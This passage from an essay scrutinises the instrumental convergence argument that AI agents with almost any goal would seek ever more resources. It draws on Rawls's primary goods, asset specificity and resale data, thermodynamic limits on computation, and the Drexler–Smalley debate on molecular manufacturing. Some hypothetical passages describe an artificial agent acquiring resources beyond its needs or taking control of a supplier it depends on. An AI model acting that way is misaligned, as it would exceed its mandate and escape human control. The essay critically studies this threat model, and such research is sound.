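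Thorstad doesn't think known failures come close to this. In one of them, an agent trained to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. As he says, this is fairly mild misbehaviour in a simple system. It also shows that an agent may pursue a resource well beyond the point where it helps with the intended goal, so we couldn't infer how much of a resource an agent would seek even if we knew exactly how useful it was.

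### Primary goods

Political philosophers had a similar argument in the 1970s. Sharadin compares convergent instrumental reasons with John Rawls's "primary goods". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it or their own aims. To choose, they would need some idea of what was good for them. Rawls answered that a rational person would want certain goods whatever else they wanted. These include rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

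In 1973, Adina Schwartz and Thomas Nagel each objected that primary goods favour some plans of life over others. More income greatly helps someone who wants to sail around the world, but it may do little for someone who wants to live in a village where everyone shares a faith, because that person most needs the other villagers. Someone may also think that wealth beyond a modest level makes a good life harder to live.

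A resource's usefulness can also vary between agents that have the same goal. Amartya Sen argued in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. Someone who uses a wheelchair, for example, may need more money than someone else to get around the same city. Similarly, if one of two theorem provers with identical goals has chips that use twice as much electricity, it could need more money than the other to prove the same theorems.

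Rawls had already acknowledged in 1971 that some people might not want more primary goods, but said that nobody would have to accept them. This is a good answer when a society is handing out shares. It doesn't help much with instrumental convergence, because an agent has to act to acquire resources and can't always give them up afterwards without some loss.

In later work, Rawls based primary goods on what free and equal citizens need to cooperate and to form and revise their aims. He told Sen that he assumed citizens had at least the basic abilities required for cooperation, and that legislation could deal with needs caused by illness and accidents. These replies make his theory easier to defend by saying more about the people it applies to. The instrumental convergence argument is about agents with almost any goal, so defending it in the same way would make it apply to fewer agents.

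### Which goals escape?

The examples so far illustrate three main kinds of exception. Some goals, like the milk errand, leave too little time to use additional resources. Other goals conflict with having the resources, as being middle class conflicts with extreme wealth. An agent may also need only a limited amount and not care about tiny improvements in its chance of success. This last exception depends on how the agent makes decisions as well as on what it wants.

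Almost all of these agents still need some resources. The milk costs money, and the robot that fetches it needs power. The exceptions mainly show that agents may have no use for more resources after a certain point, which is a problem for the argument only if it depends on agents continuing to acquire them.

It is harder to say how many goals extreme resources don't help with. Sharadin suggests there may be infinitely many. Gallow proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. But infinitely many exceptions could still make up a tiny share of the goals agents are likely to have. To measure that share we need a probability distribution over goals, and the six-histories example shows how much can depend on which distribution we choose. One commenter on Gallow's draft argued that the only distribution that isn't arbitrary is the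 one produced by the procedures people actually use to train AI systems.

I think the objection succeeds against the claim that more resources help with nearly every conceivable goal, without limit. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that more resources help with open-ended goals when an agent has time to use the resources and doesn't mind having them. Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" is compatible with the narrower claim. But if we rely on the narrower claim, we need to know quite a lot about an agent before we can predict how much it will try to acquire.

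### What would settle it

Theorists could repeat Gallow's analysis with agents that value similar worlds similarly, and vary how much they must give up to acquire resources. If most of these agents still chose to acquire resources in many environments, his result would no longer be a good reason for doubt.

To test Sharadin's claim on actual AI systems, we would need a broad sample of the goals they pursue, including any that their designers didn't intend. We could then compare how well the systems achieve each goal with no resources, a moderate amount and a very large amount, taking into account the time and effort of acquiring them. If the largest amount helped with only a few goals, Sharadin would be right about these systems. If it kept helping with most of them, the exceptions would be much less important.

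## The case that most assets are tied to one use

### Six kinds of specificity

An agent has to acquire particular things rather than resources in general, and many of these things, such as a printing press bolted to the floor of one building, are worth much less for any other use. This is asset specificity. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) point out in *Intangible Asset Specificity* that it can tie an asset's value to a particular user as well as to a particular use.

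Much of the theory comes from the economist Oliver Williamson, who wanted to explain why firms make some things themselves and buy others. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) lists six forms of asset specificity. A coal-burning power plant next to a mine is specific to its site. A machine can be physically specific because its design suits one product, and people's skills can be specific to the job in which they learned them. Dedicated assets are those a supplier adds for one customer. For example, Fisher Body greatly expanded its capacity in 1919 to make car bodies for General Motors. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, notes that Fisher Body could not have switched this capacity to other carmakers immediately or without cost.

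The other two forms are brand names and timing. Timing matters for newspapers, which need a press that is close to their readers and can print at short notice. Book publishers plan further ahead, so they can use presses anywhere in the country.

These forms mix dependence on a use with dependence on a partner. The economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward call an asset "plastic" if it has a wide range of uses. As *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007) explains, a delivery truck is highly plastic, while a steel mill can make little besides steel. The power plant beside the mine is more restricted than either, because it has one use and also depends on that mine.

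### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, measure this dependence by an asset's quasi-rent, which is its value in its present use minus its value in the next best one. In their example, a publisher pays the owner of a printing press $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500, which leaves $4,000, just enough to cover what the owner paid for it. If the owner moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in only $1,000 a day. The quasi-rent is therefore

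$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000

In the formula from the first section, *k* is 0.25, because the press keeps a quarter of its value when it moves.

If a second publisher would pay up to $3,500 a day for the press where it stands, the first publisher could break the agreement and offer only slightly more than that, and the owner would have no better alternative. This is called hold-up, and it puts $2,000 of the $3,000 quasi-rent at risk. Without the second publisher, all $3,000 would be at risk. The owner can also hold up the publisher by threatening to withdraw the press when the newspaper has no other way to print.

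### What used equipment fetches

Economists have measured how much value real equipment loses when it is resold. In *Displaced Capital* (2001), Ramey and Shapiro followed the equipment of three large aerospace plants in southern California that shut down or wound down after the Cold War. They recorded the price and buyer of more than 20,000 lots, which sold for $18.7 million in total. For 127 of the more valuable pieces, all from one plant, they also knew what the firm had originally paid, and they adjusted those prices for inflation and age to estimate what it would cost to replace each piece.

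On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. Much of the loss was unrelated to age. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that a machine tool bought new for $100,000 and resold at once would fetch about $38,000. For the same purchase price, a forklift would fetch $59,000, and a gantry profiler, a machine at least 75 feet long that cuts large pieces of fuselage or wing, would fetch $17,000. They also mention a profiler that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500.

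They explain the losses by noting that equipment has many features, only some of which are useful in another industry. One company outside aerospace bought a wind tunnel capable of winds up to 270 miles per hour. It rents the tunnel for $900 an hour to customers such as architects and designers of bicycle helmets, most of whom need only low speeds. Other aerospace firms had more use for such features and paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable equipment. Even so, three-quarters of the equipment by value went to buyers outside the industry, so much of it was still useful elsewhere.

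The industry was shrinking at the time, which probably lowered prices. But aerospace equipment may be unusually easy to sell. An auction expert told Ramey and Shapiro that it rated 10 out of 10 for resale to other sectors, while steel industry equipment rated 2.

A larger data set comes from Kermani and Ma, in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*. American firms that reorganize under Chapter 11 of the bankruptcy code have to report what their assets would fetch if they closed down instead. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these reports, filed between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, fixed assets such as buildings and machinery would recover 35% of their book value, meaning what the firm paid minus depreciation. The figures vary a great deal:

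| Industry | Fixed assets | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation services | 62% | 36% |
| Chemicals | 24% | 49% |
| Restaurants | 19% | 15% |
| Car dealers | 4% | 88% |

A single firm's assets can differ widely in how useful they are to others. A car dealer's cars are useful to almost any driver, but its fixed assets are worth very little to anyone else. A restaurant's fixed assets and inventory are both worth little to others, because much of the fixed investment goes into decorating rented premises and the inventory is mostly fresh food.

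These numbers are mostly appraisers' estimates, not sales. They agree fairly well with the auctions: the implied recovery for aerospace machinery and equipment is 32%, against Ramey and Shapiro's 28%. Kermani and Ma also find that three physical properties explain nearly 40% of the variation between industries: how expensive assets are to move, how much design work goes into them, and how fast they wear out. They extrapolate that assets with no transport costs, customization or depreciation would recover about 100%.

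Kermani and Ma's figures for intangible assets, such as patents, licences and customer data, are less reliable. They report an average recovery of 25%, which Payne-Mann and Sloan cut to less than 3%. Kermani and Ma counted what a firm could get for intangibles it had developed itself, but left out the cost of developing them. Payne-Mann and Sloan had to estimate that cost, partly by assuming that 30% of selling and administrative spending creates lasting assets. They admit these assumptions are rough, but even a large error would leave recovery well below 25%.

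People seem to lose much less of their value than machines do when they move to different work. Ramey and Shapiro cite a Rand study of Californian aerospace workers who left their firms and remained employed in the state. These workers' wages fell by 4–5% on average, although a quarter of them lost 15% or more. The comparison is loose, partly because the study couldn't follow workers who left California, but it suggests that the ability to learn new tasks is far more general than most of the equipment people use.

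### Why an agent might specialize

Firms buy equipment that is specific to one use, even though they could lose a lot by reselling it, because it is often better at its job. Williamson notes that designers can make a product less specific only by sacrificing some performance. Flexibility can also cost money. Managers of a car plant told Ramey and Shapiro that they had paid an extra 10 or 15% for machine tools that were easy to reconfigure.

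Whether a flexible asset is worth its higher price depends on how likely the plan is to change. Suppose an ordinary machine tool costs $100,000 and loses $62,000 if its owner has to sell it, while a reconfigurable one costs $112,500 and can switch to the new job at no loss. The reconfigurable tool is the better purchase only if the chance of a change is above about 20%, because the owner pays the extra $12,500 either way but avoids the $62,000 loss only if the plan changes.

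An agent that knows what it wants should therefore invest less in flexibility and more in assets that suit its goal. Bostrom's own argument strengthens this point, because he expects agents to protect their final goals from change. A company may drop a product when fashions shift, but an agent that will always want girders doesn't need to keep its assets adaptable in case it later wants theorems instead. It may still be unsure about the best way to make girders, so it has some reason to stay flexible, though less than most firms have.

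One objection to the convergence thesis is that if assets designed for one use work better than general ones, agents with different goals should acquire different things. A theorem prover would buy computers designed for searching through proofs, and a girder maker would buy a rolling mill. Both might start by earning money, but their assets would differ once they spent it.

### One use, many goals

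An asset with only one use can still serve a very wide range of final goals, so the objection's inference from one use to one goal is too quick. A lithography machine, for example, prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers and is good for almost nothing else. But the wafers become chips, and chips can help an agent prove theorems, run a steel mill or plan a war.

Resale studies measure only *k* in the formula. The convergence thesis also depends on *u*, how useful the asset is for each goal if the agent keeps it. A lithography machine can have a low *k* for every conversion but a high *u* for many goals. So the 28 cents per dollar in the aerospace auctions doesn't measure how many final goals the equipment could serve.

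The firms in these studies are also a poor test of whether different goals lead to different assets, because firms with the same goal can own very different things. A chemical company and a restaurant chain both aim to make money, but their assets differ because they specialize in different work.

An asset can be tied to one use without being tied to one final goal, because its product may serve many goals. The gantry profiler is specific to shaping aircraft parts, but aircraft carry people and freight for all sorts of purposes. The power plant beside the mine is also use-specific, but the electricity it makes has even more uses.

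Some assets are goal-specific. A library of chess openings helps an agent win at chess but, apart from any prize money, helps with little else. A marsh fenced and flooded to suit one species of frog is valuable to an agent that wants the species to survive, but a theorem prover would have no reason to maintain it. A warehouse full of paperclips is an extreme case. To a paperclip maximizer it is part of the goal itself, but almost everyone else needs far fewer paperclips.

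Use-specific assets still limit convergence in one respect, because agents need them in different proportions. Nearly every agent that builds anything could use some steel, but a girder maker needs far more than a theorem prover. Once the prover has enough steel, a second steel mill doesn't help it. An agent that can trade may not want a mill at all, since it can buy the steel.

An agent with no trading partners has to make everything itself. The first section described a theorem prover with no buyers for its steel mill, but left out the steel the prover would need to house and power its computers. Since it can't buy steel, the prover has a reason to keep the mill running, at least until it has all the steel it can use. An agent without trading partners has a harder time selling specific assets, but it also needs more of them. Solitary agents with different goals might therefore own more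 of the same kinds of machines than agents that can trade.

Specificity can also lead an agent to acquire more than it otherwise would. If a theorem prover's data centre can get electricity from only one power plant, the plant's owner can hold up the prover, as the publisher could hold up the owner of the press. Klein and colleagues argue that the more specific such assets are, the more likely one party is to own both. They point out that newspaper publishers generally own their presses while book publishers don't. Williamson reports that more than 800 empirical tests of the wider theory existed by 2006 and that they broadly supported it. These tests concern firms, but an artificial agent that depended on one supplier would have a similar reason to take control of it. We would have to know what the agent already owned to predict which supplier that would be.

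### When an owner can sell

Resale can make even a goal-specific asset useful for other goals. The theorem prover could sell the frog marsh to a conservation charity and buy computers. The price would depend on how many buyers want the marsh and how quickly the theorem prover has to sell.

Assets resell best when many buyers want to use them in the same way. Ramey and Shapiro asked Todd Pulvino to run a similar analysis on 391 sales of used aircraft between 1978 and 1991, when the airline industry was growing. After allowing for age, he found a discount of about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Although an airliner is useful for little except flying, its owner could sell it almost as if it were a general asset.

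A seller in a hurry gets a lower price. An earlier working-paper version of *Displaced Capital* contains a model in which the price depends on how specific the asset is, how few buyers there are, and how impatient the seller is. Sales from the aerospace plants seem to fit this model. One plant belonged to a firm with plenty of cash, which negotiated private sales for four months before holding an auction. Two-thirds of the private sales by value were to other aerospace firms. A second plant belonged to a heavily indebted firm that went straight to public auctions, where less than 5% of its sales were to aerospace firms. Ramey and Shapiro estimate that equipment sold privately to an aerospace firm fetched 54% more than comparable equipment sold to an outsider at auction. An agent that has to sell equipment to buy more compute this week may have to accept the auction price.

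Waiting to sell doesn't help much if the best buyers have no money. *Does industry-wide distress affect defaulted firms* finds that creditors of failed firms recover less when the whole industry is in trouble and its surviving firms are short of cash, particularly if other industries can't easily use the assets. Ordinary business conditions may have a smaller effect. Kermani and Ma find that when an industry's sales growth is 10 percentage points higher, recovery is only 1.5 points higher.

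A seller also needs a title that buyers trust. A thief can use a stolen gantry profiler, but a careful buyer will worry that the real owner will take it back. Selling an asset, like using money, depends on other people recognizing a claim, so an agent may control an asset that it can't sell for anything near its usual price.

An agent with nobody to trade with can only transform what it has. Ramey and Shapiro remark that a wind tunnel would be worth much more if it could be broken down and rebuilt as another machine at no cost. Bostrom's mature technology would come close to allowing this. The tunnel's matter remains after the aerospace industry has finished with it, and most of what a buyer won't pay for is the way that matter is arranged, so easy rearrangement would remove much of the loss. Without such technology, a solitary agent would have to keep the tunnel as it is.

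### What would settle it

To find out whether specificity limits convergence in practice, we need to compare agents with different final goals, and organizations are a possible start. Researchers could list what a monastery, an army, a chess club and a conservation charity own, then ask how much of the others' property each would keep for its own use if the property were free and could not be resold. Without the ban on resale, each would accept anything it could sell. If each would keep most of what the others own, specificity mainly affects the proportions in which agents want resources, but if they would turn most of it down, the objection is much stronger.

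All these organizations consist of people, who need heating and somewhere to sleep whatever their goals. A better experiment would give artificial agents different goals and the same starting budget in a simulated economy, and record what they acquired with and without a market. Specificity would seriously limit convergence if the agents' holdings soon had little in common and no agent had much use for what the others had bought. It would matter much less if the agents first built up similar stocks of power plants, factories and computers, and only later turned to goods specific to their goals, such as paperclips.

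## Whether free energy is a currency common to all goals

Printing presses, steel mills and computers running theorem provers serve different goals, but they all need energy. Energy is therefore the most promising candidate for a resource useful for every goal. To be a common currency, as money is within an economy, it would also have to be exchangeable for whatever else an agent wants. There is much better evidence that every agent needs energy than that agents can exchange it for everything else they want.

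### Energy that can do work

Energy that can do work can run out, even though no process creates or destroys energy. When a press turns electricity into heat, all of the energy is still there, but an engine can get work from heat only while the heat flows from something hot to something colder. Where everything is at the same temperature, an engine can't get any work from the heat, however much there is.

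For example, a kilogram of water at 87 °C gives off about 251 kilojoules of heat as it cools to 27 °C, the temperature of a warm room. A perfect engine could turn only about 22 of those kilojoules into work. In surroundings at 7 °C, the same water could do about 40 kilojoules of work, and in surroundings at 87 °C it could do none.

Physicists have several measures of this. The Helmholtz free energy of a system is

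*F* = *U* − *TS*

Here *U* is the system's internal energy, *T* its temperature, and *S* its entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements it could be in. The fall in *F* is the most work the system can do while its temperature stays at *T*. Hall and McWhirter (2023), in *Maximum power in evolution, ecology and economics*, define exergy as the work a system can do as it comes into equilibrium with its environment. The hot water therefore has 22 kilojoules of exergy in the warm room and 40 in the colder surroundings. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. (The "free energy" in Karl Friston's theory of the brain is something else, a statistical quantity that puts an upper limit on how surprising a brain's sensory input is.)

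### From organisms to any agent

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann argued in 1886 that living things compete for the low entropy that becomes available as energy flows from the hot sun to the cold earth. He thought they don't compete for raw materials, since air, water and soil are abundant, or for energy, since every body contains plenty of it as heat.

Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, argued that natural selection favors organisms that capture more available energy than their competitors, and so tends to increase the flow of energy through living systems, as far as other constraints allow. According to *What did Lotka really say?*, a later reassessment, he was thinking of exergy rather than energy.

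In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger (1944) wrote that an organism stays alive by drawing "negative entropy" from its environment, a term Léon Brillouin later shortened to negentropy. In a note to the chapter, Schrödinger said that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for physicists. He also took back his mockery of menus that list the energy in each dish, because organisms get rid of entropy by giving off heat and need to replace that energy.

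All three wrote about organisms, which mostly need free energy for the same things, surviving and reproducing, so their work can't show that agents with very different goals would need it too. Omohundro's claim that every computation and all physical work require free energy is broader, and it needs support from physics rather than biology.

### The price of a bit

Almost any goal involves changing something and making the change last. A ball that rolls into a hollow without friction rolls up the other side and out. To stay in the hollow, it has to lose energy, usually as heat. Keeping things as they are often takes free energy too, because heat, wear and decay disturb them. A museum whose only goal is to preserve its paintings still has to run the air conditioning.

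For computation, we can calculate a minimum price. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing information necessarily gives off heat. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, derive his result from two basic laws, the conservation of energy and the rule that total entropy never decreases:

1. A memory of *N* random bits has 2^*N* possible states, so its entropy is *Nk* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Setting every bit to 0 removes this entropy.
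2. Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.
3. Raising the entropy of surroundings at temperature *T* by Δ*S* takes an amount of heat *T*Δ*S*.
4. That energy has to come from somewhere, so the agent must supply at least *NkT* ln 2 of work.

At 300 K, about the temperature of a warm room, the price of one bit is

*kT* ln 2 = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

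Experimenters have tested this bound since 2012. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) cites tests on nanomagnetic memory bits and on a single atom. *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping* (2025) explains that any erasure that takes a finite time gives off extra heat, so real erasure always dissipates more energy than the bound.

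The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. At Landauer's price, this would pay for

3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second

The true maximum is slightly lower, because a few percent of the energy in sunlight can't be turned into work, even by a perfect engine. The agent would also have to get rid of the heat, and to radiate that much into space at 300 K, it would need the outer surface of a sphere about 1.7 times as wide as Earth's orbit. To use all the Sun's free energy in this way, an agent would therefore need a great deal of matter as well.

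### One bit for one bit

Landauer's bound is in joules, but Bennett and colleagues argue that negentropy is the more basic resource, and that one bit of it erases one bit of error. An ideal engine running between a kilogram of water at 87 °C and another at 7 °C could erase about 7 × 10²⁴ bits before both reached 47 °C. Two kilograms of water that start at 47 °C contain the same total energy, but can't be used to erase even one bit without something hotter or colder.

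The same rate applies whatever the temperature of outer space. Bennett and colleagues use this to answer a proposal that advanced civilizations should save their resources for a colder universe.

Erasing information doesn't have to use up energy. In *Information erasure without an energy cost* (2010), the physicists Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett describe a memory whose 0s and 1s differ in angular momentum rather than energy. An agent could erase it by exchanging angular momentum with a supply of ordered spins, which would use up the spins' order instead of energy. This makes little practical difference if such supplies are only a small part of the negentropy in nature, as assumed in the waiting proposal. But an agent with a large enough supply could do some of its erasing without free energy in the usual sense.

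### Computing without erasing

The bound applies to erasing information, and a computer can do much of its work without erasing any. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so information has been lost. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs.

The leftover information would eventually fill the memory, but Charles Bennett, a co-author of the 2019 comment, had found a way around this by 1973. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear everything else. According to *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), Bennett showed in 1982 that a device can in principle gain and store information reversibly too, so only erasure unavoidably increases the entropy of the surroundings. In *The nature of self-improving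 artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro predicts that the drive to be efficient would lead advanced systems to adopt reversible computing.

Two costs remain in practice. A computer has to spend some negentropy to keep a calculation moving forwards, and this cost per step falls as the steps get slower. It also has to correct errors, and if errors occur at a constant rate, slower steps allow more of them. If each step takes a time *t*, its total cost is roughly

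*a*/*t* + *bt*

where *a* and *b* depend on the hardware. The cost is lowest when *t* = √(*a*/*b*), and it is then 2√(*ab*). Better hardware reduces both numbers, but as long as there are errors the cost never reaches zero. Bennett and colleagues say that sculpture on the scale of a galaxy would face a similar limit, with leftover friction in place of errors.

Engineers have only begun to make these savings. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* describes Ice River, a test chip from the London company Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. It saves energy partly by changing voltages gradually, which is slow. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told the physics website FirstPrinciples that halving a chip's clock speed cuts its energy use to a quarter, so twice as many chips could do the same work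 at the same speed on half the power. If so, an agent short of free energy could compensate with more hardware.

Today's machines are far from the bound. The most energy-efficient supercomputer in June 2026 was KAIROS in Toulouse, according to *Highlights* (2026) from TOP500, which ranks the world's supercomputers. KAIROS does 73.28 billion operations per second for each watt, or about 13.6 trillionths of a joule per operation. It also ranked first in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* reports that none of the ten most efficient machines changed position between June and November 2026.

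That is nearly five billion times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. But each operation combines two 64-bit numbers into one, so a computer that doesn't keep the inputs has to erase at least 64 bits. Allowing for this, KAIROS uses about 74 million times the minimum. The figure covers the whole machine, including the energy it uses to move data. Chips that run AI models often use shorter numbers, which take less energy but also contain fewer bits. Some of the waste comes from storing bits as electric charge. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes much of the heat from erasing a bit to discharging the capacitors that hold it.

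Any agent that runs on current hardware could in principle do millions of times as much computing with the electricity it already has, because its machines are far less efficient than physics allows. This gives it a reason to improve its technology before looking for more energy, although each extra joule would also be more useful after the improvement.

### When something else runs short

Free energy could be necessary for every goal without being what most agents are short of. Boltzmann's argument depends on this distinction. Organisms also need air and water to live, but he thought they had no need to compete for either because there was enough for all.

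Suppose a theorem prover has a two-megawatt power supply and 1,000 processors that use a kilowatt each. It can't run without electricity, but a third megawatt wouldn't help it until it had more processors. Supercomputer centres were in a somewhat similar position in late 2026. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that few new machines joined the ranking because AI companies were buying so much of the available memory and other components.

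An agent that is short of free energy may still be unable to use the sources it finds. In the Bit Universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, there is only one kind of energy and it works anywhere, but real sources differ. The physicist Francis Simon pointed out to Schrödinger that people can't live on charcoal, although charcoal and oxygen together are a source of free energy. Likewise, a robot with a flat battery can't recharge itself from a lump of uranium. If every atom in a kilogram of uranium-235 split, it would release as much energy as roughly 90 million kilograms of charged lithium-ion batteries hold, but recharging the robot with it would require a reactor, a generator and a charger.

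Exergy measures how much work each source could do with ideal machinery. In the formula from the first section, the actual machinery determines *k*, the share of value that remains after conversion. Electricity comes closest to being interchangeable, since a joule from a solar farm runs a motor as well as a joule from a reactor, but only for agents connected to the grid.

The value of free energy to an agent also depends on how fast the agent needs it. A battery delivers the most power when the device it runs has the same electrical resistance as the battery itself, but half of the energy then heats the battery. A device that draws power more slowly wastes less. The ecologist Howard Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued in 1955 that many systems face this trade-off and produce the most useful power at about half of their ideal efficiency. Gallow's milk robot, for which every second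 of delay counts, might accept that loss. An agent with a thousand years to finish its work could avoid most of it, so the same store of free energy is worth more to that agent.

### Matter and prices

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in the 1970s that matter sets a limit separate from energy. Coins wear down and tyres leave rubber on the road, and he held that no amount of energy would let us collect and reuse all the scattered material. Critics replied that an agent with enough free energy could collect the atoms, however widely they were scattered.

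The critics seem to be right about the thermodynamics. The least work needed to pick out one atom from an ideal mixture is *kT* ln(1/*x*), where *x* is the share of atoms of that kind. If one atom in a trillion is copper, collecting a kilogram of copper takes at least 1.1 million joules, about enough to bring three litres of water to the boil. But a real machine would have to sort through a trillion atoms for every one it kept. Georgescu-Roegen's claim is much more convincing as a description of existing technology than as a law of physics.

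Some ecologists and economists have gone further and measured the value of everything in energy. In the simplest energy theory of value, a product's value is the energy it took to make it. Odum developed a refined measure called "emergy", the total available energy of one kind that a product requires directly or indirectly. Hall and McWhirter report doubts about its accuracy, because it is unclear how far back in time to count the energy used.

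Most economists reject energy theories of value. They object that value depends on what people want as well as on what production uses up. Digging a hole and filling it in again takes diesel, but few people would pay for the result. Other inputs are scarce too, so an hour with a surgeon can cost far more than an hour of leaf-blowing even if it uses less energy. Nearly every product requires some steel, if only in the machines that made it, so the same reasoning would support a steel theory of value. Georgescu-Roegen also rejected the energy theory, despite his interest in thermodynamics.

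We can't tell how much steel or time an agent would give up for a joule of free energy unless we know what it wants and what it already has. This is a good objection to calling free energy a currency, but it barely weakens the claim that agents generally need it, because agents can all have a use for more free energy without valuing other things in joules.

### Violins and forgiveness

Some goals depend on things that free energy can't produce. A collector who wants a violin that Stradivari made won't be satisfied with a new one, even if it matches the original atom for atom. If the owner refuses to sell, the collector could use energy to break in and take it. But force doesn't help someone who wants a friend to forgive them freely, because forgiveness given under threat isn't free.

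These agents still need some free energy. The collector has to keep the violin from drying out, and the person who wants forgiveness has to stay alive long enough to ask. Bostrom's argument about extra defences applies to the collector, who could always pay for better locks and guards. It applies less strongly to the person who wants forgiveness, because guards and computers add little once the friend has heard the apology.

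### What would settle it

Few dispute that agents need free energy. To find out how often a lack of it limits them, researchers could take varied projects, such as a data centre, a farm, a hospital and a telescope, and give each 1% more free energy while keeping everything else the same. They could then do the same with materials, equipment and time. If energy made the largest difference in most cases, that would justify its special place in the convergence argument. Agents would have more reason to seek other things if extra energy often had almost no effect. If the exchange rate between energy and the other inputs was similar in every project, that would be strong evidence that energy works as a currency.

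For agents with much better technology, the largest unknown is how far reversible computing can go. If engineers could nearly eliminate the energy lost to errors and friction without needing enormous amounts of hardware, an agent that mainly wanted to compute would soon have all the free energy it could use. If those losses remained high, or if most goals turned out to involve a lot of physical construction, an agent would have a reason to keep looking for more free energy.

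## Whether any matter can be turned into anything else

With enough free energy, an agent might be able to use any kind of matter it found, turning granite into processors and seawater into steel. The mature technology Bostrom describes comes close to this, but nobody has built a machine that can do it for arbitrary matter. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known proposal for one.

### Factories made of molecules

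Drexler presented his idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and made the technical case for it in *Nanosystems* (1992). He came to call it molecular manufacturing, which means using programmed machines to build large objects by placing atoms or molecules. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to meet in the right way. In what Drexler calls mechanosynthesis, a machine would instead hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot so that a bond forms only there. In one of his designs, a tool carrying a pair of carbon atoms pushes them into a strained bond on the workpiece. It then twists 90 degrees to break one of the two bonds holding the pair to the tool, and pulls away to break the other.

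Small machines can work very fast. If a metre-long robot arm makes one movement a second, an arm a millionth of its size can make a million movements a second, because its parts travel a millionth of the distance. A factory full of tiny arms could therefore produce a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. *Nanosystems* describes a desktop system that weighs about a kilogram and makes about a kilogram of product an hour.

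If a single arm placed two carbon atoms per step and took a million steps a second, it would need about 800 million years to build a gram of diamond. The proposal therefore depends on enormous numbers of arms, and the obvious way to get them is to have factories build more factories. In 1986 Drexler warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could threaten life on Earth. By 2003 he was describing desktop factories with computers and conveyors rather than roaming swarms.

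If a one-kilogram factory copied itself every hour, and every copy did the same, the factories would weigh about 17,000 tonnes after a day. At ten million joules per kilogram, a typical amount for chemical processing, the last hour of copying would take about 23 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. Such factories could run short of power long before they ran short of matter.

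### Fingers, enzymes and water

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that such machines were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes him as saying that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". Smalley objected that a chemical reaction involves an atom's neighbours as well as the atom itself, so a machine would need a finger to control each of them, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. The fingers would also be sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

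*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced the letters in which the two men continued the argument. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms are already held in place by their bonds to one another. He pointed out that enzymes do precise chemistry without any fingers.

Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from and what they could make. Known enzymes work in water, so they can't build anything that water would destroy. Living things can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, or copper. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. He said that chemists already produce metals, semiconductors and diamond by other methods, and that he would add control over the position of the reacting molecules. If a reaction gave the wrong product, an engineer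 could change the conditions or choose something else to build. Smalley thought that the conditions and targets that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

The fingers objection fails against what Drexler proposed, but the short-list objection is more serious for the convergence argument. A machine that could build perfect diamond and little else would be extremely useful, but it wouldn't make matter interchangeable. Drexler's answer allows for this, since choosing another target means giving up on the first.

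Drexler wrote in a 2004 letter, reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis requires water. This is weak evidence against the claim, because few chemists had any reason to join the argument.

The US Congress requested an independent assessment of molecular manufacturing, published in the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in experiments. It concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and recommended funding researchers who could produce demonstrations. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903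 study of space rockets, written before engineers had built any, and to studies of space elevators, which are still unbuilt.

Errors are a particular problem because they add up. If one step in a billion goes wrong, an object that takes a trillion steps will contain about a thousand mistakes. Cells check and repair their work, and factories reject bad parts. A molecular factory would need something similar, or a design that still works with a thousand atoms out of place.

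### Carbon pairs on silicon

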